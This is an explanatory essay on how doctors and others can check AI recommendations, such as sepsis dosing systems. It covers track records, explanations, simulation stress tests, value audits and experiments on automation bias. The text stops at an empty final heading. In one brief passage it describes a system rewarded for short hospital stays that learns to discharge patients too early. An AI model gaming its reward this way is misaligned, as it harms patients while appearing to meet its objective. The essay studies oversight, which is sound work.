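# Verifying AI advice in high-stakes decisions: explanation, simulation and audit of values

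## What would it mean to verify AI advice?

Verifying AI advice means finding out, before anyone acts on it, whether there are good enough grounds for following it. Here, an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes a course of action for a specific case (a recommendation), and a person, the decision-maker, accepts, changes or rejects it and is responsible for the result. Much everyday advice doesn't need to be verified. A driver who follows a navigation app into a traffic jam loses twenty minutes and learns something about how reliable the app is. Verification matters where a mistake is grave or permanent, and where outcomes come too late or too rarely for the decision-maker to learn from them. Three checks are available: asking the AI for its reasoning, testing the recommendation in a simulation, and examining whether the AI pursues a goal that the people concerned would endorse.

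### The example: a dose in intensive care

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by severe infection. In the UK it affected about 250,000 people a year before the COVID-19 pandemic and killed 48,000 of them, according to a trial-registry entry, Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and, in severe cases, with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure and keep blood flowing. Nobody knows the best doses. NIHR Imperial BRC (2018), a London research centre, noted that doctors have no clear indicators for when to start vasopressors or how much fluid to give, and that treatment varies enormously as a result.

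That uncertainty attracted AI researchers. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from data which sequence of actions earns the highest total reward. Their program, the AI Clinician, learned from records of past patients and the doses their doctors chose. Later systems kept much the same set-up. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes a program that receives a summary of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data for each four-hour period, then picks one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 possible combinations. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses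 the same 25 combinations with an agent built on a language model.

Suppose such a system recommends less fluid and much more vasopressor for a patient tonight than the doctor on duty had in mind. She has minutes to decide. The AI Clinician chooses its recommendations to increase the patient's expected survival at 90 days, as Komorowski and colleagues state, so the result that would bear on her decision is three months away. Even then, it will tell her little about whether the dose was right. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined external hospital datasets in which between 28% and 43% of patients with septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) died in hospital. With both outcomes this common, one patient's death or survival doesn't prove the dose wrong or right, and the doctor will never see how the same patient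 would have fared on the other dose.

### Why a good track record is not enough

People naturally ask how the system has done so far. Suppose its record is perfect, with no disastrous dose in 300 patients.

If a system fails in any one case with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run at the usual 95% confidence. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, this rate is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons reporting operations with zero complications to use the rule, and gave it for n above 30.

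For 300 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1%. A hospital that treats 2,000 such patients a year could therefore see as many as twenty disasters annually from a system with no recorded failures. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a failure.

The rule also favours the system, because it assumes that someone can recognise a failure when it happens. That is hard on a ward where a third of the patients die anyway. The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the previous 300. If the next patient differs in some way that matters to the dose, the limit for her is unknown. The AI Clinician, for example, learned from intensive-care records, but pivotal moments in sepsis care come earlier, in the emergency department. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one tries to move it there, in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model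 transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*. The advice itself can also make a case unlike earlier ones. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a program may recommend rare actions where past records offer the least support for them.

A study of vasopressin, a second drug that doctors sometimes add to the standard vasopressor, shows how far a good track record can support AI advice. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a program to decide when to start vasopressin and compared the program's choices with those of doctors in 227 US hospitals. The program would have started the drug in 87% of patients, compared with 31% for the doctors, so in at least 56% of patients it would have given the drug when the doctors did not. Where care matched the program's rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower after statistical adjustment.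 The researchers warned that something missing from the records could have influenced both the doctors' choices and the deaths, and ran several analyses to test for it.

A randomised trial then tested earlier vasopressin in 3,959 patients. Within 28 days, 31.8% of patients died under the earlier strategy and 33.0% under the later one, and HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports no reduction in mortality. The trial compared two fixed thresholds that whole hospitals adopted, whereas the program tailors its timing to each patient, so the result does not refute the program. It does weaken the simplest reading of the earlier result, that starting sooner saves lives. A single doctor will not be able to tell from her own experience whether a difference of about one percentage point is real, since a trial of nearly 4,000 patients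 could not settle it.

### Three ways for advice to be wrong

If the record cannot settle the matter, the doctor has to examine the advice itself, and what she should look for depends on how it might be wrong.

AI advice may rest on a false fact or a bad inference. The system might be using a blood-pressure reading from a loose sensor. Or it might have learned from old records that patients on high doses die more often, and concluded that high doses kill, when doctors actually give high doses to the sickest patients. One can check for such errors by asking for the system's reasoning. For example, a doctor asks why the system recommends less fluid, is told that "fluid has already built up in the lungs", and looks at the chest scan.

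Advice can also have unforeseen consequences even when its facts are true and its inferences are sound. The higher dose may be right for the patient now but dangerous if his heart weakens overnight, or if the infusion stops for ten minutes while a nurse changes the pump. A stress test is a deliberate search in simulation for conditions under which the recommendation fails. The simulation would be a digital twin, a model of this particular patient updated with his latest measurements. The doctor, or software working for her, would run the recommended dose through many versions of the coming night and look for those in which the patient comes to harm.

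The advice may also serve a goal that the decision-maker would reject. The sepsis programs have different goals. The AI Clinician maximises expected survival at 90 days. The 2025 graph-based system gets a single reward at the end, +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not. Kalimouttou and colleagues used a weighted mixture of death in hospital, blood pressure, lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), an organ-failure score and the dose of the standard vasopressor. Under the first two objectives, surviving on permanent dialysis counts the same as walking out of hospital, though the patient might see a large difference. A value audit examines what the AI optimises and whether the people concerned would endorse it. Here it would mean finding out what the system counts as success and asking the patient or his family whether that would be success for him.

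Errors and checks match only loosely, as a flaw in sepsis research shows. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Shengpu Tang and colleagues found it. Researchers divide each patient's record into windows of equal length and pair the patient's state in each window with the treatment in that window. But the state is a summary available only at the end of the window, after the doctor has chosen the treatment. Suppose a nurse starts a vasopressor at one o'clock and the patient's blood pressure has recovered by four. The program learns as if the healthy pressure had prompted the high dose. Tang's group found this mistake in 80% of the papers they checked, including their own earlier work. In their simulations, systems with the flaw overtreated or undertreated in nearly half of patient states.

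Asking for reasons probably would not expose this faulty reasoning. If asked to explain a dose, such a system could cite blood pressure and lactate, which is what a doctor expects to hear. Testing on past records also fails to reveal the fault if those records have the same misalignment, and the scores then look excellent. The researchers had to ask how the data were indexed, and then use simulation to measure the damage.

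Simulated changes to a patient can also uncover bad reasoning in other ways. In work listed in the programme of the American Medical Informatics Association, Ren and Liao audited two treatment programs by checking how the recommended dose changed with rising lactate, a sign of worsening shock. One program lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, against treatment guidelines. Mistaken goals often show up as bad consequences. In Zhao's example, a system rewarded for short hospital stays can learn to discharge patients too early. A stress test might reveal the early discharges, but only an examination of the objective would explain them. A doctor who fixed the discharges one by one would leave the cause in place.

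### What it means to rely on advice well

Checks are worth having only if they change what people do. Researchers use "reliance" to mean acting on an AI's advice, as distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system but follow it because she has no time, or think highly of it but overrule it in a particular case. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

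To measure these things, experimenters usually ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 such experiments and the schemes for scoring them. One widely used scheme looks only at cases where the person and the AI start out in disagreement and one of them is right:

| Doctor's first choice | AI's recommendation | Doctor's final choice | Name |
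|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | Incorrect self-reliance |

The scheme leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can then tell whether the person relied on the AI or already thought the same. This is reasonable for measuring reliance, but it excludes cases that matter for safety. When a doctor and the system make the same mistake, nothing prompts a second look, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they already agree with its conclusion.

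Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor in 80. If she always follows the AI, the pair gets 90 right, which is better than she does alone but requires no judgement from her. To get more than 90 right, she must override some of the AI's ten wrong recommendations without overriding as many of the right ones. Verification therefore has to help her tell the wrong recommendations from the right ones.

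Using any of these terms requires somebody to know which advice was right. Experimenters know because they choose tasks with known answers, but the doctor doesn't. When the disagreement is about goals, there may be no single objectively correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* observes of personal and moral advice. For example, a patient who would refuse months of intensive care and another who would accept anything for a chance to live could both be right to want the same system to recommend different doses.

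### Checking one recommendation or checking the system

The doctor could ask whether anyone has checked the system that produces the doses, rather than checking tonight's dose herself. Some researchers think this is the only question worth asking. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) compares AI with medicines. Patients take drugs whose mechanism nobody can explain, because staged trials have shown that the drugs work and monitoring continues after release. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) make a similar policy case for validation before and after deployment, outside auditors and legal liability.

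For sepsis, Zhao describes six levels of checking. The first is to check whether the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense, including who chose the objective. The next three are to check whether past records can support a comparison at all, estimate how well the system would do, and run stress tests. The last two are studies on working wards and monitoring after launch. Most published work has stayed at the lower levels. The AI Clinician's developers planned to go further by running it in two NHS hospital trusts in "shadow mode", where the system produces doses that the doctors on duty never see. Because no patient receives these doses, this approach puts nobody at risk, but it also cannot show whether the doses would have helped.

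The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug is the same molecule in every patient, while an AI produces a new recommendation each time. A system that passed its tests in one hospital may also fail in another that keeps its records or staffs its wards differently. Even a perfect trial yields only an average, so a doctor who learns that the system is right nine times in ten still does not know whether its recommendation for a particular patient is right.

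*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the recommendation in front of her, and that most explanations do not. But checking case by case can miss systematic errors. The timing flaw could make many doses slightly wrong while each looked plausible, and a doctor who examined every one carefully might approve them all. Only someone looking across thousands of patients, or at the code that prepared the data, would notice.

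The three checks differ in how much they examine the single case and how much the whole system. Asking for reasons mainly checks the single case. A stress test also examines one recommendation, but its result is no more reliable than the digital twin, which someone must have tested beforehand. A system's recommendations usually share one objective, so auditors can examine it once for all patients, but someone still has to judge whether it suits tonight's patient. In United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol*, Tshilidzi Marwala lists the question of whether the user's situation differs from the conditions in which the system was trained. Evidence about the system applies to tonight's patient only if the situation does not differ. To judge that, someone has to know both the patient and the training data, and one person on a night shift rarely knows both.

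## Can people catch wrong advice, and do explanations help?

A doctor who receives an AI's recommendation without reasons can still check it against her training and the patient in front of her. People who propose human oversight as a safeguard assume such checks are enough to reveal the AI's mistakes. Researchers can test this by knowingly giving doctors wrong advice and observing how they respond.

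### Noticing that a system has failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 30 qualified doctors and 18 final-year medical students an AI that became less and less reliable. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with the AI's verdicts to help them. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate. It was actually right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

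The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Since there are only two possible answers, anyone who notices that an AI is always wrong can get every answer right by reversing its verdicts. Instead, the participants ended up agreeing with a wrong verdict about 42% of the time. After the experiment, only one in eight reported noticing that the AI had got worse, and three in eight did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

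Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. One proposed remedy, cognitive forcing, is to design tasks so that people must think for themselves before they can accept advice. To test this, half of the participants had to classify each heart sound before they saw the AI's classification, and could then revise their answer. This did not help. On the last ten recordings, the people who classified first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's classification first.

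One possible reason, which Schlicker and colleagues suggest tentatively, is that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement rather than the AI's. The answers people gave before seeing the verdict did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so they could still tell a normal heart from an abnormal one. But their confidence in these answers dropped, and it dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did.

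This is too little evidence to give up on cognitive forcing. Each group had only 24 people, who heard isolated recordings without the other information a doctor would have, and a real malfunction might be subtler or come and go. *In Search of Verifiability* describes earlier work which found that cognitive forcing can raise accuracy, though it takes more time and effort. The experiment does show that a doctor can form a correct opinion and then abandon it after seeing a wrong one from a machine.

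It also shows that a person and an AI can each make the other worse. While the AI was 90% accurate, people using it scored 81%. Once the AI deteriorated, people using it did better than the AI but worse than they did unaided. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the pair beats the AI, or if it at least does no worse than the unaided person. Their participants missed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad.

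Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The supposed AI rated the first ten correctly, to establish its credibility, and then got 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

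Harmful advice also gets past clinicians outside the laboratory. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that built a language model into their electronic records. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 patient encounters from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The system also did good, as the final notes in 118 encounters fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version. Records alone cannot show how many clinicians considered the harmful advice and agreed with it, and how many never read it closely.

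### Warnings, training and second opinions

Training physicians to use AI does not seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions had none.

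General warnings do little either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on false but plausible AI answers. In one, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which helps explain the difference. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so a doctor who takes it seriously still doesn't know which ones to check.

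*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to direct doctors' attention to doubtful cases. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a green, amber or red light. Three language models from different families scored each recommendation, and the rating was the average of their scores. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in marked the diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence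 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, though the interval includes very small benefits. The trial presented the two pieces of information together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The larger doubt is that the researchers inserted the errors by hand, and three other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. But models trained on similar material can make the same errors on their own, and then the light would be green when it should be red.

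### When an explanation makes checking quicker

The doctor learns from a traffic light that she should look harder, but not what to look at. An explanation could show her that. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out.

If an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit but gives no explanation, a person can either trust it blindly or solve the maze herself, in which case the AI has saved her no work. If the AI also draws the path, she can check within seconds whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, in which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is fast.

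By contrast, an explanation can mislead someone judging whether a film review is favourable. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI calls a review positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. The highlights are accurate and the reasoning looks sensible, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The person can only discover this by reading the whole review, which they would have done without the AI. The explanation takes time to read and makes a wrong answer look right.

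The same kind of explanation can let a person verify one answer but not another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm is enough to verify the AI's answer. A small change to the question can also make an explanation less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI claims one is the nearest. Drawing the path to that exit no longer helps much, because the other two might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that the person would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

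A simple calculation shows how much quick checking could be worth. Suppose that a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem herself whenever it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability a and she is right with probability h, and if the cases that the AI gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest, then together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a)h.

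With an AI that is right 90% of the time and a doctor who is right 80% of the time, this gives a combined accuracy of 98%. Even a very poor AI can be useful under these assumptions. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is 80% accurate gains two points from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, because she can discard its wrong answers and use the right ones.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments to support their argument. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24 it did not, and 21 of those showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction would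 be, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were public and could easily have seen verifiability wherever an explanation had worked.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what people use when they can check an AI's answer. They asked 208 people recruited online to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open the documents on which the AI had based its verdict, and some people also received a written explanation. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, though they went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. The more people trusted the AI, the more they relied on its explanations rather than the documents.

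The documents in that experiment were one click away, and ease of access matters. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, people clicked on at least one of an AI's cited sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Even so, overreliance was lower when the AI cited sources. Blanchard and colleagues similarly conclude from the experiments they reviewed that source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

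Checking a recommended dose for a patient with sepsis is more like checking the film review than the maze. A doctor can check on the scan whether fluid has built up in the lungs, and has good reason to stop if it has not. But finding fluid does not establish that the recommended dose is right. To judge that, the doctor would still have to weigh the lungs against the kidneys and the blood pressure, which was the original problem. One of the 21 results without any gain came from an experiment on sepsis treatment.

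### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The best evidence that reasons can help experts comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing their answers as free text. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw output from the language model GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer.

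Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw the plain diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate and those who saw the list were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the steps helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

The 12.2-point figure combines the effects of the AI's diagnosis and its explanation. A better measure of the explanation's effect is the difference from the plain diagnosis, which was 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps than when it gave a plain answer (80% compared with 75%). If every radiologist followed the AI on that case and would otherwise have got it wrong, it would account for five of the 7.2 points.

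Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. They also compared the formats using only the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a plain diagnosis, and the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. The second test is the cleaner comparison, but it leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, so it could miss a real effect.

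When the diagnosis was right, the radiologists agreed with it in 90.8% of cases where the reasoning was also right and in 94.0% of cases where the reasoning was wrong. If they had been using the steps to find errors, they should have agreed less often when the steps were wrong. But some may have already known the answer and not cared how the AI reached it. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% went along with the step-by-step version and 30.6% with the plain version, which gave no reasons. So writing out the steps did not make wrong diagnoses easier to reject, compared with giving no reasons.

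Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, giving the AI's top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so people stop thinking of others. This seems plausible, and the warning is useful because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and might expect a list to protect them from error.

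GPT-4 alone outperformed all four groups of radiologists, so the pairs did not achieve complementary performance. A radiologist who copied every step-by-step diagnosis would have scored 80%, above her group's average. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because typing answers to cases from a published quiz differs from reading scans on a ward. The researchers found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the cases.

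Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found no comparable effect of format when they gave 22 general practitioners lung cases with the AI's reasoning laid out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout affected how long the doctors took, how hard the work felt and how much they trusted the AI, but not how often they were right. However, the doctors chose from three options and averaged more than 95% correct even with the less reliable AI, so better explanations could hardly have improved their accuracy. All four layouts also included reasons, so the experiment could not test whether reasons are better than none.

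### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

These diagnostic experiments have a correct answer that somebody can look up. For the doctor with a sepsis patient, the closest experiment is reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the team. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician examined the mannequin and the records, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and then saw a recommendation presented as an AI's. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe.

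The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This is much better than the heart-sound results, but the conditions favoured the physicians. They had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, whereas the people listening to heart sounds believed that theirs was 96% accurate. The unsafe doses were also extreme. In one scenario, the AI recommended a very large increase in the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were leaking. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such doses may have inflated the share that physicians stopped.

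The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. How much this matters depends on how common unsafe advice is. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, but a hospital would not knowingly install a system with that rate. If only ten recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, and doctors stopped the same shares as in the experiment, they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be dangerous. Stopping the safe ones does little harm if they are no better than what the doctors would have done anyway, but if they are better, patients lose much of the benefit.

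The AI's screen also showed four kinds of explanation: the system's own estimate of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five pieces of patient data that mattered most, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system. The researchers had physicians wear eye-tracking glasses to find out whether they used these explanations, and got usable data for 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that physicians looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommended dose. The explanations received about 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

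With 19 people, the experiment was too small to rule out a real increase. Even so, the physicians evidently could reject most of the dangerous doses without studying the explanations more closely, and they did not look again at the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. Most likely, they compared the AI's dose with their own and saw that it was absurd. This method works for a tenfold overdose but would miss a dose that is somewhat too high, because the physicians' own choices for the same patient varied widely enough to include it.

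The physicians nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the four kinds were unrelated to how much they had looked at each. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they like the explanations will therefore learn little about whether the explanations protect patients.

### Accepting more advice or telling right from wrong

An explanation can improve decisions without helping people detect errors. If an AI is usually right and people reject its advice too often, anything that makes them accept more of it, even a plausible tone of voice, will raise their accuracy. To test whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, researchers have to measure accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

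*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used cars. The 240 participants looked at photographs and specifications of cars for sale and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. An AI based on GPT-5.1 gave its opinion on each car, and the researchers selected the cars so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. Half of the participants also read a written explanation. Some saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict.

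With explanations, people followed 74.6% of the right advice, up from 69.9%, but were no better at catching errors. They corrected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They still made more correct decisions overall because three quarters of the advice was right.

Whether this would be so with another AI depends on how often it is right. Call the AI's accuracy a. Suppose an explanation raises adherence to right advice by g percentage points and lowers the correction of wrong advice by l points. The change in the share of correct decisions is then

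a × g − (1 − a) × l.

For explanations, the net gain is 4.7a − 2.3(1 − a). At an accuracy of 75%, this is about three points, which matches what the researchers observed. The gain falls to zero when a = l / (g + l) = 2.3 / 7.0, or about 33%. Below that accuracy, explanations would do more harm than good. If explanations only raised people's acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, g and l would be equal and the break-even point would be 50%.

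Showing the separate verdicts on photographs and specifications was riskier. People followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%), and this time both changes were statistically significant. The formula gives 4.9a − 6.1(1 − a), so the AI would have to be right more than about 55% of the time for people to benefit from seeing the separate verdicts.

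These break-even points are low, but they are calculated as if every mistake were equally bad. A person can lose some money on a car by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice. In intensive care, following a dangerous recommendation can be far worse than ignoring a helpful one. If it is k times as bad, the second term must be multiplied by k, and the break-even accuracy becomes kl / (g + kl). The table applies this formula to the figures for explanations.

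| AI's accuracy | Net effect when all errors are equally bad | Net effect when following wrong advice is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.2 | −9.2 |
| 75% | +3.0 | −2.2 |
| 90% | +4.0 | +1.9 |

With k = 10, the AI must be right 83% of the time before explanations are worth having, and with k = 100, 98% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. The 2.3-point fall may not be real, and if it is zero, explanations do no harm at any accuracy. People might also respond differently when the AI is more or less accurate, or when a life depends on the answer. But the calculation shows that an explanation can improve average accuracy and still be a bad idea where rare errors are catastrophic.

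In the same experiment, when the photographs and the specifications led the AI to the same verdict, people who could see this followed its advice more often. They had no good reason to, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Seeing the two disagree did not change people's decisions. These results are a reason for caution about the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested, which also shows how far several assessments agree. Such a signal helps when assessments that agree are more likely to be right, and somebody needs to establish that before doctors see the signal.

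Other work also finds that people tend to accept AI advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations appeared to make people rely more on an AI's predictions, without making their decisions more accurate or their confidence better matched to their accuracy. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The explanations also made response times longer and more variable, which matters when someone has only minutes to decide.

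A doctor may have to decide whether to follow a recommendation without being able to tell if it is right. Fok and Weld argue that researchers are unfair to judge such decisions by their outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They propose calling reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right, given what she knows at the time. This is hard to fault as a general policy, but a doctor who follows it using past accuracy alone will never do better than the AI. To do better, she needs to know something that distinguishes this case from the others, just as an experienced photographer knows that snow is a reason to override a camera's automatic exposure.

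### Why the studies disagree

Reviews of many experiments find that explanations add little on average. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. A medical review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, includes 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

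Researchers disagree partly because they use different comparisons. An AI with explanations nearly always looks good compared with no AI, because the measured gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. In the radiology experiment, the gain was 12.2 points over no AI and 7.2 points over AI advice without explanations, before adjusting for the AI's better answers.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the relative skill of the person and the AI. If the AI is much better than the person, an explanation that merely persuades people will raise their scores, and researchers may mistake this for understanding. If the AI is worse, the same explanation will lower their scores, even in an experiment with the same design. As AI becomes more accurate, persuasive explanations will look more successful than they did with older models in experiments that count only correct decisions, even if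 people are no better at catching the remaining errors. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone.

Haag found that the type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. This is what one would expect if Fok and Weld are right that an explanation's value depends on whether the person can use it to check the answer. Highlighted text, for example, can settle a question about a birthplace but mislead someone about a film. A radiologist who reads that a lesion has a certain shape can look at the scan, while someone without her training can only judge whether the sentence sounds sensible. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that the benefit of AI support depends on the task, and that researchers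 should measure both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the AI's errors.

Finally, the experiments used very different errors. A physician can easily reject an absurd dose, and she can hear a heart murmur that the AI missed if she trusts her own ears. Three other language models may detect an error in a written case. Intensive-care physicians stopped 83% of the extreme doses, while inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience explains some of this difference, but much of it probably reflects how obvious the errors were. Hospitals worry most about errors that look like good advice. When a vasopressor dose is only moderately wrong, experts disagree and no one can look up the answer, so researchers could not score the doctors' decisions without first settling what the right dose was.

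## Does an explanation give the AI's real reasons?

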